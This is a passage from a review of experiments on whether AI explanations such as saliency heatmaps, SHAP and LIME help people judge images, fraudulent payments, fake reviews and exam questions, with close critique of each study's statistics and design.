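Bold marks a statistically significant improvement on the baseline. The plain saliency method, which marks the pixels where a tiny change would most affect the output, tied for last among the real methods on wolves and for first on leaves. Colin and colleagues suggest that its speckled maps suit fine details such as leaf veins but make a large patch of snow hard to recognise. Grad-CAM's coarse maps show large areas better than fine details. If Colin and colleagues are right, a method's usefulness depends on the size of the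 feature it has to show.

Faithfulness, measured by deletion, did not predict usefulness in these results. The relation was weak and possibly negative, and the least useful methods on wolves and leaves had some of the best deletion scores. Insertion and a third faithfulness metric predicted usefulness no better. With only six methods per problem, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.8 to be statistically significant, so a moderate positive relation remains possible. But these results give developers no reason to expect that a method with a better deletion score will produce more useful heatmaps.

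Colin and colleagues also tried two other computed scores. The first estimated the heatmap's complexity from how much a standard image format can compress it. Simpler heatmaps were more useful on wolves, but the results for leaves were inconclusive. The second measured how similar the highlighted patches look in the two classes. A heatmap can show that the model uses the ears, but if both kinds of fox have similar ears, the viewer still doesn't know what about them matters. Similarity was high for every method on the foxes, where no heatmap helped, and usually lower on the other problems.

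This makes similarity a promising warning sign, though Colin and colleagues examined it only after seeing that heatmaps had failed on the foxes. Their data also include an exception. Integrated Gradients helped people significantly on leaves, even though its similarity there was 0.41, as high as that of any method on the foxes.

### Ratings, predictions and scores for the same heatmaps

*What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) compared ratings, predictions and automatic metrics in a single study. Each of the 166 participants, all graduates in information and communication technology, saw one of three kinds of heatmap. For each of 12 categories, they looked at three photos with heatmaps, estimated how often the classifier was right about that category, and predicted which of six more photos it would label correctly.

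| | Grad-CAM | Guided Backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction, from 1 to 5 | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.87 |
| Error in estimating the classifier's accuracy, in points | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong predictions about single photos | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.127 | 0.069 | 0.128 |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Share of heat inside the object's box | 39% | 44% | 41% |

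Satisfaction and trust did not differ significantly between the methods, but people estimated the classifier's accuracy best with Grad-CAM. Guided Backpropagation, which mostly highlights edges, came first on four of the seven automatic metrics. Deletion and insertion are both meant to measure faithfulness, yet Guided Backpropagation scored better on deletion and Grad-CAM scored better on insertion.

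Kares and colleagues then checked whether people estimated the classifier's accuracy better for categories whose heatmaps had better scores. They tested seven metrics for each of the three methods. Of the 21 results, five were significant in the expected direction, seven were significant in the opposite direction, and nine were not significant. Deletion and the share of heat inside the box did best, with significant results in the expected direction for two methods and no significant result for the third.

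Even these results are weak evidence for the metrics. Everyone saw the same 12 categories, so each metric had only 12 values per method to compare with people's errors. The statistical model allowed for differences between participants but not between categories, so it treated roughly 2,000 answers as far more informative about the metrics than they were. If people happened to find one or two categories especially hard, that alone could produce statistically significant results in either direction.

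### Changing only the explanation

A more basic weakness of comparing explanation methods is that they differ in more than faithfulness. Grad-CAM produces soft blobs and Guided Backpropagation produces thin edges, so people may do better with one of them because of how it looks. To isolate the effect of faithfulness, a researcher has to vary it and keep everything else the same.

Experiments with wrong explanations partly address this question. In *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2023) asked 136 people to identify 12 birds, first alone and then with an AI's suggestion and an explanation. The AI's suggestion was right for half the birds. Each explanation, produced by a model, was either a sentence describing the bird or three similar photos. The researchers sorted the explanations by whether they fitted the species the AI had named.

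Non-experts were right 49 percent of the time when the photos fitted the AI's suggestion and 37 percent when they didn't. With sentences instead of photos, the gap was smaller, 49 against 43 percent. For experts, "correct" photo explanations made the AI's wrong suggestions look convincing. When experts had identified a bird correctly and the AI then suggested the wrong species, they kept their own answer 57 percent of the time if the photos didn't fit the AI's suggestion and 29 percent if they did.

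But an explanation that fits the suggested species need not be faithful to the model. In one case, the AI misidentified a Tennessee warbler as an orange-crowned warbler, and the three photos offered as an explanation all showed Tennessee warblers. Morrison and colleagues counted this explanation as incorrect, even though the program had chosen the photos by their similarity inside the network, so they may have accurately shown which images the network represented as similar. When the AI was wrong and the photos didn't fit its suggestion, they often matched the bird on the screen, so the experts may simply have seen the right answer in the photos.

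Wrong explanations can also do harm after people stop using the AI. In *Don't be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2024), 160 people classified architectural styles. Incorrect explanations of correct advice impaired their decisions with the AI and their later performance without it. A study that scored only the advice people accepted would miss the later harm. But plausible explanations do not always persuade people. In *My, my, how can I resist you?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues), participants saw an AI's guesses about which Eurovision songs had won. They tended to stick to their own intuition, and those given plausible but unfaithful explanations followed the AI less often than those given none.

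In all these experiments, people could partly rely on their own eyes or knowledge, which may hide the effect of a poor explanation. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* removed that help and varied the explanations' correctness by degrees. Its 200 participants predicted whether a simulated AI would label wavy lines Class A or Class B. The researchers generated each line at random, then added a peak for Class A or a valley for Class B at a random position. Because the lines already had other peaks and valleys, people needed the heatmap to know where to look, though it did not reveal the class.

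The researchers lowered the correctness by sliding the highlighted region sideways. At 70 percent correctness, for instance, 70 percent of the region still covered the peak or valley that mattered, and the rest covered an irrelevant stretch next to it. Participants practised on 20 lines with feedback and then predicted 20 more without it.

| Correctness of the heatmap | Correct predictions | People who could name the AI's rule |
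|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Accuracy was significantly lower at 70 and 55 percent correctness than at 100 percent. The comparison between 85 and 100 percent was inconclusive, with an estimated loss of 6.6 points and a plausible range from a loss of 14.8 to a gain of 1.7. The experiment found no further loss between 70 and 55 percent and ruled out one of 10 points or more.

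According to the paper, this suggests a threshold below which further errors in the explanation make no difference. But people shown heatmaps that were 70 percent correct were already only 54 percent accurate, and guessing gives 50 percent, so their accuracy had little room to fall. An easier task might show a steady decline. The experiment also had no group without a heatmap, so it can't show whether a heatmap that is 70 percent correct is worse than none.

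Of the 51 people shown fully correct heatmaps, 23 got at least 80 percent of the predictions right, while many others stayed near chance, a split the averages don't show. Nobody shown heatmaps that were 70 or 55 percent correct got more than 75 percent right. Even so, 40 and 37 percent of these two groups, respectively, said they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59 percent of those shown fully correct heatmaps.

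This experiment is the best evidence so far that faithfulness can affect what people learn about a model, and it weakens the case for dismissing faithfulness because of the earlier correlations. Perhaps the methods in those studies were too similar in faithfulness, or differed too much in other ways, to show an effect. But the experiment doesn't validate deletion or insertion scores. The researchers knew the right answer because they had built it in, whereas a developer with a real model has to estimate correctness with metrics that can disagree. It also doesn't show how large a difference in those scores would correspond to the drop from 100 to 70 percent. The task was again forward simulation, and the AI was always right, so participants never had to catch its mistakes.

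### What an auditor needs

Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, see no consensus on what heatmaps are for, and how much faithfulness matters depends on the purpose. Nguyen and colleagues' participants only had to decide whether a label was right, but an auditor, like the compliance officer in the loan example, has to find out what the model uses. Dasgupta and colleagues say models need explanations partly because they might rely on socially unacceptable criteria. The heatmap that highlights whatever stands out in an image helped people judge labels about as well as Grad-CAM did, but it would look the same for a fair classifier and a biased one.

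An auditor also needs explanations to be faithful on the cases the model will handle. Dasgupta and colleagues point out that their measures of faithfulness depend on the data. For example, an explanation of an animal recogniser can safely ignore marsupials in North America but not in Australia. Likewise, a bank that opens a branch in a new region should measure faithfulness again on the applicants there.

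This is a good argument for faithful explanations, but a weaker one for the current scores. Of the experiments above, Colin and colleagues' wolf problem comes closest to an audit, because the model had a hidden fault that participants could discover. Several heatmap methods helped them a good deal, but faithfulness scores did not predict which ones. Researchers can also plant a fault in a model's training data and count how many people find it. Colin and colleagues describe one such experiment with synthetic images, in which neither counterfactual nor concept-based explanations helped people do better than having no explanation.

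## Fraud analysts: two studies of one task with different conclusions

Most participants in the experiments so far were lay people doing tasks that researchers had set up, whereas fraud analysts judge payments for a living. Two studies tested explanations on the same three analysts, using real payments to one online retailer and the model that the retailer already used. *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) found that the analysts were most accurate when they saw neither the model's score nor an explanation. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2024) found that the score made them faster and more accurate, and that adding explanations to the score slowed them down.

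Several people, including Jesus, worked on both studies. The 2024 paper calls its conclusion "drastically different" from the earlier one. That is a fair description of the findings on the effect of the score, but the two studies' results on what explanations add to the score are much closer than it suggests.

### Payments the model leaves to people

The retailer's model is a random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees. It gives each payment a fraud score from 0 to 1000. The retailer automatically approves payments that score below 500, about 82 percent of the total, and declines those above 617, about 3 percent. Analysts review the payments in between, along with some that the retailer's rules flag.

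For each payment, an analyst sees the billing and shipping addresses, the items, the type of device and browser, the location of the internet connection, and the history of the card or account. The cases are hard because the payments that the model can classify easily don't reach the analyst. The score is also less informative than it would be across all payments, since most of the reviewed scores lie within a narrow band.

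### The 2021 study

Jesus and colleagues selected payments from November 2019 with known outcomes, about half of them fraudulent. The analysts could only approve or decline each payment. They first worked with the payment data alone, then with the data and the score, and finally with an explanation as well.

The explanations came from three methods: LIME, TreeInterpreter (an attribution tool for tree-based models), and a version of SHAP for decision trees. Each explanation listed the six features that contributed most to the score, with those that pointed to fraud in red and those that pointed to an honest payment in green. All three methods used the same display format, so the layout could not cause a difference between them.

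| What the analysts saw | Payments | Correct decisions | Frauds caught | Honest payments blocked | Seconds per payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 200 | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 |
| Data and score | 200 | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 |
| Data, score and LIME | 300 | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 300 | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 |
| Data, score and SHAP | 300 | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 |

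The score saved the analysts about 15 seconds per payment but lowered their accuracy by 11 points. The loss in accuracy had a p-value of 0.08, which Jesus and colleagues count as statistically significant because they set their threshold at 0.10 instead of the usual 0.05.

With explanations, accuracy was 5.5 to 8.7 points higher than with the score alone. Amarasinghe and colleagues write that the 2021 study by Jesus and colleagues found a statistically significant gain in accuracy from explanations, but the study reported that the improvement over the score was not significant. The confusion is understandable because the study's abstract says that all three explanation methods improved accuracy over the score and doesn't mention significance. A simple test of SHAP against the score gives a p-value of about 0.06, which would pass the 10 percent threshold. But SHAP had the best result of the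 three, and testing only the best result makes a false positive more likely. Jesus and colleagues tested all the groups together, found nothing conclusive, and did not compare pairs.

The drop in accuracy with the score is also less secure than it looks. If a share p of the payments is fraudulent, then

accuracy = p × (share of frauds caught) + (1 − p) × (share of honest payments approved)

The figures in the table fit this equation only if about 46 percent of the payments were fraudulent in the data-only group and 53 percent in the score group. The analysts approved most payments, so they were more accurate when more of the payments were legitimate. If half the payments had been fraudulent in both groups, the same rates would give accuracies of about 60 and 53 percent, a gap of 7 points instead of 11. The gain from SHAP would also shrink, from 8.7 points to 6.8.

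The analysts rated each explanation as they went. TreeInterpreter got the most positive answers, although the analysts were least accurate with it, by a margin that could easily be due to chance. Their ratings matched their performance better on speed: they rated LIME significantly lower than the other two for helping them decide faster, and they were slowest with it. LIME's explanations were also repetitive, using only 34 of the model's 111 features, and one feature appeared in about 90 percent of them.

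The methods often gave different explanations for the same payment. SHAP and TreeInterpreter shared 53 percent of their listed features, while LIME and TreeInterpreter shared only 23.5 percent. An analyst asking why a payment scored 580 could therefore get quite different answers, depending on which tool the company had installed.

### Bringing the study closer to the job

In *Explainable Machine Learning for Public Policy* (2020), Amarasinghe, Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani had discussed what a realistic test of explanations needs. The 2024 paper draws four requirements from that work:

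- Task: people do the real task, and the researchers score it by what the organisation is trying to achieve.
- Data: the cases come from the real application, with all their complications.
- Users: the participants are the experts who normally do the work.
- Inference: the comparisons isolate what the explanation adds, with enough cases and a suitable analysis.

Studies often meet some of these and miss others. Amarasinghe and colleagues cite a study of anaesthetists that had real experts but no group that saw only the model's prediction. The 2021 fraud study had that group, as well as real payments and professional analysts, but its version of the task was unrealistic. Half of its payments were fraudulent, compared with about 15 percent in the analysts' normal work. It also counted every mistake equally, whether the payment was for $10 or $1,000, and whether the analyst had approved a fraudulent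 payment or rejected a legitimate one.

The 2024 study used the actual fraud rate and restored the analysts' usual option of escalating a suspicious payment to a senior colleague. The researchers also raised the number of payments to 500 in every arm and asked the same questions about confidence and information after each decision, including in the arms without explanations.

They also added two placebo arms. In one, the display listed features picked at random, and in the other, it listed features that could not matter, such as the seconds on the payment's timestamp or the last two digits of the internet address. If analysts decided just as well with these as with SHAP, any benefit of SHAP would come from having an explanation on the screen, not from its content.

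### Percent dollar regret

To score decisions by their effect on the business, Amarasinghe and colleagues defined percent dollar regret. It is the share of the possible revenue that the retailer loses through wrong decisions. Written with totals, the formula is

regret = [ (β + δλ) × B + α × M ] / [ (1 + λ) × H ]

where B is the dollar value of the honest payments that analysts blocked, M is the value of the frauds they missed, and H is the value of all the honest payments. The other symbols are assumptions about the business, which the researchers based on data and on conversations with the analysts:

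- λ = 3: a satisfied customer's future purchases are worth three times the current one.
- β = 0.5: half of blocked customers give up on the purchase, while the others pay some other way.
- δ = 0.1: one blocked customer in ten never comes back.
- α = 3: a missed fraud costs three times the value of the payment.

The last figure covers the refund to the card's owner, the lost goods and the processing charge, as well as the risk of attracting more thieves and of penalties from card processors. The paper prints α as −3, which makes sense as a contribution to revenue, but in the formula for regret a negative value would make every missed fraud improve the result. The 2022 preprint describes a penalty of three times the payment's value, so the cost must be positive.

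Under these assumptions, approving an honest payment of $100 is worth $400 to the retailer. Blocking it costs $80, made up of $50 for the lost sale and $30 for lost future purchases. Approving a fraudulent payment of $100 costs $300, nearly four times as much as blocking an honest one.

Suppose an analyst reviews 20 payments of $100 each, of which 3 are fraudulent. The possible revenue is 17 × $400, or $6,800.

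| Mistakes | Accuracy | Cost | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses one fraud | 95% | $300 | 4.4% |
| Blocks three honest customers | 85% | $240 | 3.5% |
| Approves everything and misses all three frauds | 85% | $900 | 13.2% |

An analyst who misses one fraud is more accurate than one who blocks three legitimate customers, but costs the retailer more. An analyst who approves every transaction without looking is as accurate as one who catches every fraud but blocks three legitimate customers, and costs the retailer almost four times as much.

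An escalated payment counts as correctly decided, on the assumption that the senior analyst gets it right, but adds 600 seconds to the decision time. An analyst who escalated everything would have zero regret, so regret is meaningful only alongside decision time. Regret also depends on the assumed costs, which would differ for a retailer with different margins or more loyal customers. The researchers varied these costs and report that their findings held.

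### The 2024 results

The last column below leaves out the time added for escalations. It subtracts 600 seconds for each escalated payment from the published average.

| What the analysts saw | Correct | Frauds caught | Honest payments blocked | Escalated | Regret | Seconds | Seconds without penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 76.6% | 48.6% | 18.7% | 5.9% | 9.5% | 79 | 44 |
| Data and score | 82.2% | 49.3% | 12.0% | 2.2% | 8.9% | 51 | 38 |
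| With SHAP | 81.9% | 38.4% | 10.6% | 3.2% | 9.7% | 67 | 48 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 80.9% | 40.5% | 12.1% | 2.8% | 10.0% | 66 | 49 |
| With LIME | 83.2% | 38.7% | 8.0% | 2.6% | 11.6% | 58 | 42 |
| With random features | 82.7% | 38.7% | 10.0% | 1.2% | 9.0% | 56 | 49 |
| With irrelevant features | 81.2% | 29.9% | 9.5% | 1.6% | 9.7% | 62 | 53 |

The score raised accuracy by 5.6 points and cut the average time by 28 seconds. Both differences were significant, but regret hardly changed. The analysts blocked fewer honest customers, which is the less costly mistake, but still missed about half the frauds. This comparison is the paper's best evidence that the choice of outcome matters, because accuracy and regret were measured on the same decisions by the same people.

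Accuracy is also a poor guide here because it favors approving every payment. With 15 percent fraud, that policy would be right 85 percent of the time, more often than the analysts were in any arm. But if all payments were of equal value, it would bring a regret of about 13 percent, more than in any arm of the study.

About 22 of the 28 seconds that the score saved per payment came from fewer escalations, which the researchers had assumed took ten minutes each. The analysts' own work was only about 6 seconds faster. A retailer whose senior staff needed five minutes for an escalated case would save less time.

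Adding explanations to the score did not significantly change regret, accuracy or escalations with any of the three methods. SHAP significantly slowed decisions, by 16 seconds, as did TreeInterpreter, by 14 seconds. LIME slowed them by 6 seconds, which was not a significant difference. With all three methods, the analysts caught fewer frauds and had higher regret than with the score alone, but these differences could be due to chance.

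### Placebos and confidence

The placebo explanations had much the same effect on decisions as the real ones. Regret was 9.0 percent with random features and 9.7 percent with irrelevant ones, compared with 9.7 to 11.6 percent with the real methods. The real explanations brought no measurable benefit, so the placebos are mainly useful for understanding why decisions took longer. Without the escalation penalty, the real explanations added about 4 to 11 seconds to each decision and the placebos about 11 to 15. Perhaps any extra panel on the screen takes time to read and dismiss, even if its contents are irrelevant.

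Decisions took 11 seconds longer with SHAP than with random features. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that this may be due to the order of the arms. SHAP came first among the explanations and the placebos came last, by which time the analysts may have learned to ignore unhelpful explanations. The adjusted times don't support this suggestion, because the difference disappears once the escalation penalty is removed. The analysts spent about the same time on each payment in both arms but escalated more with SHAP.

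The analysts' opinions did differ between real explanations and placebos. With the data alone, they gave the highest confidence rating, "I'm sure", to 12 percent of their decisions. The share rose to 24 percent with the score and was more than 10 points higher still with real explanations. With placebos, confidence was about the same as with the score alone. The analysts also rated the available information much lower with placebos than with the data alone, although they could still see all the same data.

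So the analysts noticed when an explanation was nonsense, and they did not simply become more confident as the experiment went on. But although they were more confident in the real explanations, their decisions were no better. In the meal experiment, lay people preferred the kind of explanation that left more of the AI's errors uncorrected. The analysts knew their task far better, but their ratings were also a poor guide to whether an explanation helped.

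### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from the fraud rate. The 2021 study reported how often analysts caught frauds and how often they blocked honest payments, so we can use the accuracy equation to calculate how accurate the same behavior would have been with 15 percent fraud. The regret figures below use the 2024 costs and assume payments of equal value.

| 2021 arm | Accuracy as reported | Accuracy with 15% fraud | Regret with 15% fraud |
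|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 77.0% | 11.6% |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 72.1% | 13.8% |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 80.5% | 11.7% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 78.1% | 12.4% |
| With SHAP | 59.7% | 79.5% | 11.5% |

In the balanced sample, the data-only arm is the most accurate. At the real fraud rate, it is less accurate than all three explanation methods because the analysts blocked more legitimate payments without explanations. Its regret is practically the same as that of SHAP and LIME. A retailer could therefore draw three different conclusions from the same decisions, and the one from the balanced sample would fit its business least.

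The fraud rate can't explain everything, though. The score comes last in every column of this table, yet in 2024 it raised accuracy. The analysts had changed how they used it. With the score, they caught 25 percent of frauds in 2021 and 49 percent in 2024, when they also blocked fewer honest customers.

The later study changed the fraud rate, the options and the payments, and its analysts had taken part in the earlier study, so nobody can tell which difference mattered. The option to escalate may have helped, since analysts could pass on cases they would otherwise have got wrong. The realistic fraud rate may have helped too. In 2021 the analysts judged 77 percent of payments legitimate when only half were, which suggests they kept to the habits of their normal work. The poor result for the score in 2021 may also have been partly due to chance, given its p-value and the uneven mix of frauds.

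Amarasinghe and colleagues conclude that seemingly trivial design choices can produce misleading results. Their comparison of accuracy with regret supports this directly. The contrast between the two studies is weaker evidence because some of it could be due to chance. Neither study found that adding explanations significantly improved decisions over the score alone. The 2024 study also found that explanations caused a significant delay and that the score was useful on its own.

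Both studies are application-grounded under the 2017 scheme. The 2021 study used real experts and real cases, but its results were still not a safe guide for the retailer, because anyone who relied on them might have hidden the score from the analysts. The task also includes the mix of cases, the options open to the analyst and the cost of each mistake.

Balanced samples are still in use. Sharma (2026), in *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection*, gave uncertain payments from a simulated dataset to an agent built on a language model. On a balanced sample, the agent was right 65.0 percent of the time, compared with 71.7 percent for a simple cut-off on the classifier's score. When the two disagreed, the agent had usually replaced a correct decision with a wrong one, and it gave a coherent reason each time. This is a good reason not to trust a decision just because its reasoning reads well. But a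 retailer can't use the result to estimate what the agent's mistakes would cost, since that depends on how many of the payments are honest.

### Three analysts and about 75 frauds per arm

A realistic fraud rate makes a study less sensitive. Each arm of the 2024 study had 500 payments, of which 15 percent, or only about 75, were fraudulent. The analysts caught roughly 49 percent of the frauds with the score and 38 percent with SHAP. The margin of error on that 11-point difference is about 16 points either way, so SHAP might have had no effect, made the analysts considerably worse at catching fraud, or helped slightly. Regret is even less certain, because a few expensive frauds can change it a lot.

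A study would need about 380 frauds per arm to have the usual 80 percent chance of detecting a 10-point change in the share of frauds caught. At the real fraud rate, that would take roughly 2,500 payments, five times as many as the study had. A balanced sample would need fewer than 800. The smaller sample is a reasonable argument for the 2021 design if analysts behave the same way when half the payments are fraudulent, but the two studies give some reason to doubt that they do.

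The preprint calculates statistical power only for decision time, which is also the measure on which explanations had significant effects. But time may matter less to the retailer than differences in regret that the study was too small to detect. In the example with 20 payments of $100, one point of regret is worth $68, or $3.40 per payment. If an analyst costs $36 an hour, the 16 seconds that SHAP added cost 16 cents. Reducing regret by a twentieth of a point would offset that cost, while increasing it by a full point would cost more than twenty times as much as the delay. The study can't establish whether explanations had either effect, although none of the three methods had a lower average regret than the score alone.

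Another weakness is that all three analysts worked through the stages in the same order. The researchers had too few analysts to assign different people to different arms, so they assigned the payments at random instead. The analysts approved 72 percent of payments in the first stage, 81 percent in the second and between 82 and 86 percent in the third. The new information may have caused this rise, but so may practice, boredom or a growing tendency to approve. A statistical model that allowed for differences between the analysts gave nearly the same effects on time, but it could not separate the effect of the explanations from that of the order, because the order never varied.

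These three were all the analysts available for the retailer's system, so the study describes that team better than a sample of three usually would. It is weaker evidence about other teams, or about how much beginners would benefit. The analysts also got no feedback on their decisions during the experiment, and they told the researchers afterwards that learning from feedback was an important part of their normal work.

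The correct answers came from historical records, which can be wrong. If the retailer blocked a payment in 2019, the card's owner never had a charge to dispute, so it is harder to know whether the payment was fraudulent. The bank in the loan example has the same problem with the applicants it refuses. The assumption that senior analysts are always right also favours any arm with many escalations.

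In *Are model explanations useful in practice?*, Chen and Talwalkar (2023) draw a much broader conclusion from this study and a project on matching papers with reviewers. They conclude that existing explanation methods "are not useful for decision-making". The fraud study tested three methods that all produce the same kind of list, in one format, with one team. Its results give a retailer little reason to add such a list to the analysts' screen, but it did not test counterfactuals, similar past cases or other designs. Chen and Talwalkar also found it hard to get the analysts' time, since the analysts had to leave their daily work to take part. Their group has since tried using simulated users to screen explanations first.

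In interviews after the experiment, the analysts asked for changes that a better attribution formula would not provide. They wanted to see how the highlighted features had related to past decisions, so they could learn when to trust them. They also wanted the explanation to rearrange the screen and bring forward the relevant payment details, instead of adding another list to read.

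## Reviews and exam questions: does the team beat its better member?

The fraud studies used real payments and professional analysts, but there were only three analysts. Crowd workers are much easier to find, and two experiments used hundreds of them to measure how explanations affect decision accuracy. In the first, the AI was far more accurate than the participants, and explanations seemed to help a lot. In the second, the AI was about as accurate as the participants, and explanations helped no more than a simple confidence score did.

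### Fake hotel reviews

Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, asked people on Mechanical Turk whether reviews of Chicago hotels were genuine or fake. The genuine ones came from TripAdvisor, and other Mechanical Turk workers had written the fakes. The AI was a linear model, which adds up a weight for each word, and it classified 87 percent of the test reviews correctly. Each arm had 80 participants, who each judged 20 reviews for five cents a review plus a two-cent bonus for each correct answer.

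| What participants saw with the review | Correct judgments |
|---|---|
| Nothing more | 51.1% |
| The AI's label | 61.9% |
| Label and two similar reviews, one genuine and one fake | 69.7% |
| Label and heatmap of the ten most heavily weighted words | 72.5% |
| Label and a statement that the AI is about 87% accurate | 74.6% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Adding the heatmap to the label improved people's performance by 10.6 points, a larger gain than in either fraud study. But adding the one-sentence statement about the AI's accuracy instead improved it by 12.7 points, though the statement contained no information about the review on the screen.

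Lai and Tan also tried a heatmap that shaded words at random. People followed the AI's label on 73.4 percent of the reviews with the random heatmap and 78.7 percent with the real one, both significantly more than when they saw the label alone. The content of the heatmap therefore made some difference, but so did the mere presence of shading.

The accuracy statement worked in a similar way. When Lai and Tan falsely told people that the AI was about 50 percent accurate, no better than a coin toss, they still followed it more than people who were told nothing about its accuracy. The effect disappeared when the statement added that the AI would be correct 5 out of 10 times.

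Without the label, explanations helped only slightly. One participant reported looking for the words "my" and "I" because a fake review among the three practice examples contained many of them.

### Why a much better AI makes explanations look good

Suppose people working alone are right in a share *h* of cases and the AI is right in a share *a*. An explanation then persuades them to adopt the AI's answer in a share *s* of cases, but doesn't help them choose the cases where the AI is right. Their accuracy becomes

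accuracy = (1 − s) × h + s × a = h + s × (a − h)

If the AI is better than the people, any increase in *s* raises their accuracy. If the two are equally good, *s* makes no difference, and if the people are better, a higher *s* lowers their accuracy.

| | People alone | AI alone | Adopt the AI's answer in 30% of cases | Adopt it in 60% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI much better | 51.1% | 87% | 61.9% | 72.6% |
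| Equal | 84% | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| People better | 81% | 73% | 78.6% | 76.2% |

The first row uses Lai and Tan's figures for people and AI. Its last two entries almost exactly match what they measured with the label (61.9 percent) and with the label and heatmap (72.5 percent). Doubling the share of cases in which people blindly adopt the AI's answer would be enough to produce the heatmap's whole benefit.

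Other figures from the experiment suggest that people came close to following the AI blindly, though the match doesn't prove it. People who saw the heatmap followed the AI on 78.7 percent of the reviews and were right on 72.5 percent. Since the AI was right 87 percent of the time, these figures imply that people followed about 79 percent of its correct labels and 74 percent of its wrong ones. Lai and Tan did not find a significant difference between these two rates.

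Still, a website that must leave the final judgment to a person would catch more fake reviews with the heatmap than with the label alone. But it could get the same improvement by telling its staff how accurate the AI is, and a greater one by persuading them to accept every label. The experiment is therefore little evidence that explanations help people see when the AI is wrong, which is the usual reason for providing them.

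### An AI about as accurate as its users

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that this problem was common. They listed eight earlier experiments, including Lai and Tan's and the apartment and meal experiments, in which help from an AI made people more accurate but the AI alone would have done better still. When the AI is that much better, people may also have few chances to correct it, because they tend to get the same cases wrong as well as others.

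They therefore chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as an average participant. The experiment had three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive or negative, doing the same for Amazon book reviews, and answering multiple-choice questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), which require logical reasoning. In pilot studies, people working alone were right on 87 percent of the beer reviews, 85 percent of the book reviews and 67 percent of the LSAT questions. The AI was right on 84, 84 and 65 percent of the cases used in the main study.

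The study had 1,626 participants, about 100 in each arm. Each person judged 50 reviews or answered 20 LSAT questions, and learned after each one whether the answer was correct. People who judged reviews earned five cents for each correct answer, with an extra 50 cents for passing 90 percent accuracy and a dollar for passing 95. Following the AI every time would not have earned the extra payment.

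One group worked alone. A second saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, such as 62.7 percent. The others also saw one of three kinds of explanation:

- Top one: the evidence for the AI's answer only.
- Top two: the evidence for the AI's answer and for the next most likely one.
- Adaptive: the evidence for both answers when the AI's confidence was below a threshold, and for the first answer only when it was higher.

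For the reviews, the evidence was words that LIME highlighted. Another group saw adaptive explanations with phrases that a researcher had picked. For the LSAT questions, the evidence was an argument of one or two sentences. The researchers adapted the arguments for correct answers from an exam preparation book and wrote the ones for wrong answers themselves, because they had found no program that could write reasonable arguments.

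Every group that had help from the AI achieved complementary performance. On beer reviews, people alone averaged 82 percent accuracy, the AI 84 percent, and people with the AI's recommendation and confidence 89 percent. Compared with working alone, seeing the recommendation and confidence also raised people's accuracy by a relative 2.2 percent on book reviews and 20.1 percent on LSAT questions.

None of the explanations significantly improved scores over showing the recommendation and confidence alone. People who saw the top-one explanation averaged 88 percent on beer reviews, a point less than people who saw no explanation. Unlike the fraud study, this experiment was large enough for a null result to be informative. Based on the spread of the scores, the margin of error on that one-point difference is about 1.5 points, so a benefit of more than about one point is unlikely.

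### Agreement with right and wrong answers

On beer reviews and LSAT questions, people shown the top-one explanation did better than people shown only the AI's confidence when the AI was right, and worse when it was wrong. These effects offset each other in the average, for the same reason as in the loan example. The AI was right on 42 of the 50 beer reviews and wrong on 8, so a one-point gain when it was right cancels a loss of more than five points when it was wrong.

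For book reviews, however, the same kind of explanation raised accuracy by 5 percent when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the AI's mistakes on book reviews were obvious to most people, who then learned to rely on it less. When describing how they had used the AI, 30 percent of the people who judged book reviews said they mostly ignored it, compared with 23 percent for beer reviews and 11 percent for the LSAT. But Bansal and colleagues also report that people and the AI tended to make the same mistakes on book reviews, which is hard to reconcile with the AI's mistakes being obvious.

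The explanations may have added so little partly because the confidence score was already a good warning. For each kind of review, someone who checked only the 25 reviews on which the AI was least confident would have seen 7 of its 8 mistakes. About a quarter of the participants who said they used the confidence score described a cut-off below which they distrusted the AI, usually between 80 and 100 percent.

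The adaptive explanations were meant to build on this. They made people agree with the AI less often when it was unsure, but accuracy did not improve. A person who rejects a doubtful answer still has to find the right one, and evidence for two answers may raise doubts without showing which is correct.

People liked the adaptive explanations that a person had written. On beer reviews, 70 percent of those who saw them called the AI's help useful, compared with 57 percent of those who saw only its recommendation and confidence. The gap was 16 points for book reviews and 18 for LSAT questions. As with the fraud analysts, the higher ratings did not come with better decisions.

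The AI's relative accuracy doesn't fully explain the contrast between the two experiments. In Lai and Tan's experiment, people who saw only the label had no information about how far to trust it. Bansal and colleagues gave everyone who had the AI's help a confidence score for each case, which is harder for explanations to improve on than a label alone. They also told people after each case whether they had been right. Either difference could have reduced the benefit of explanations. A later section describes a reanalysis of these two experiments.

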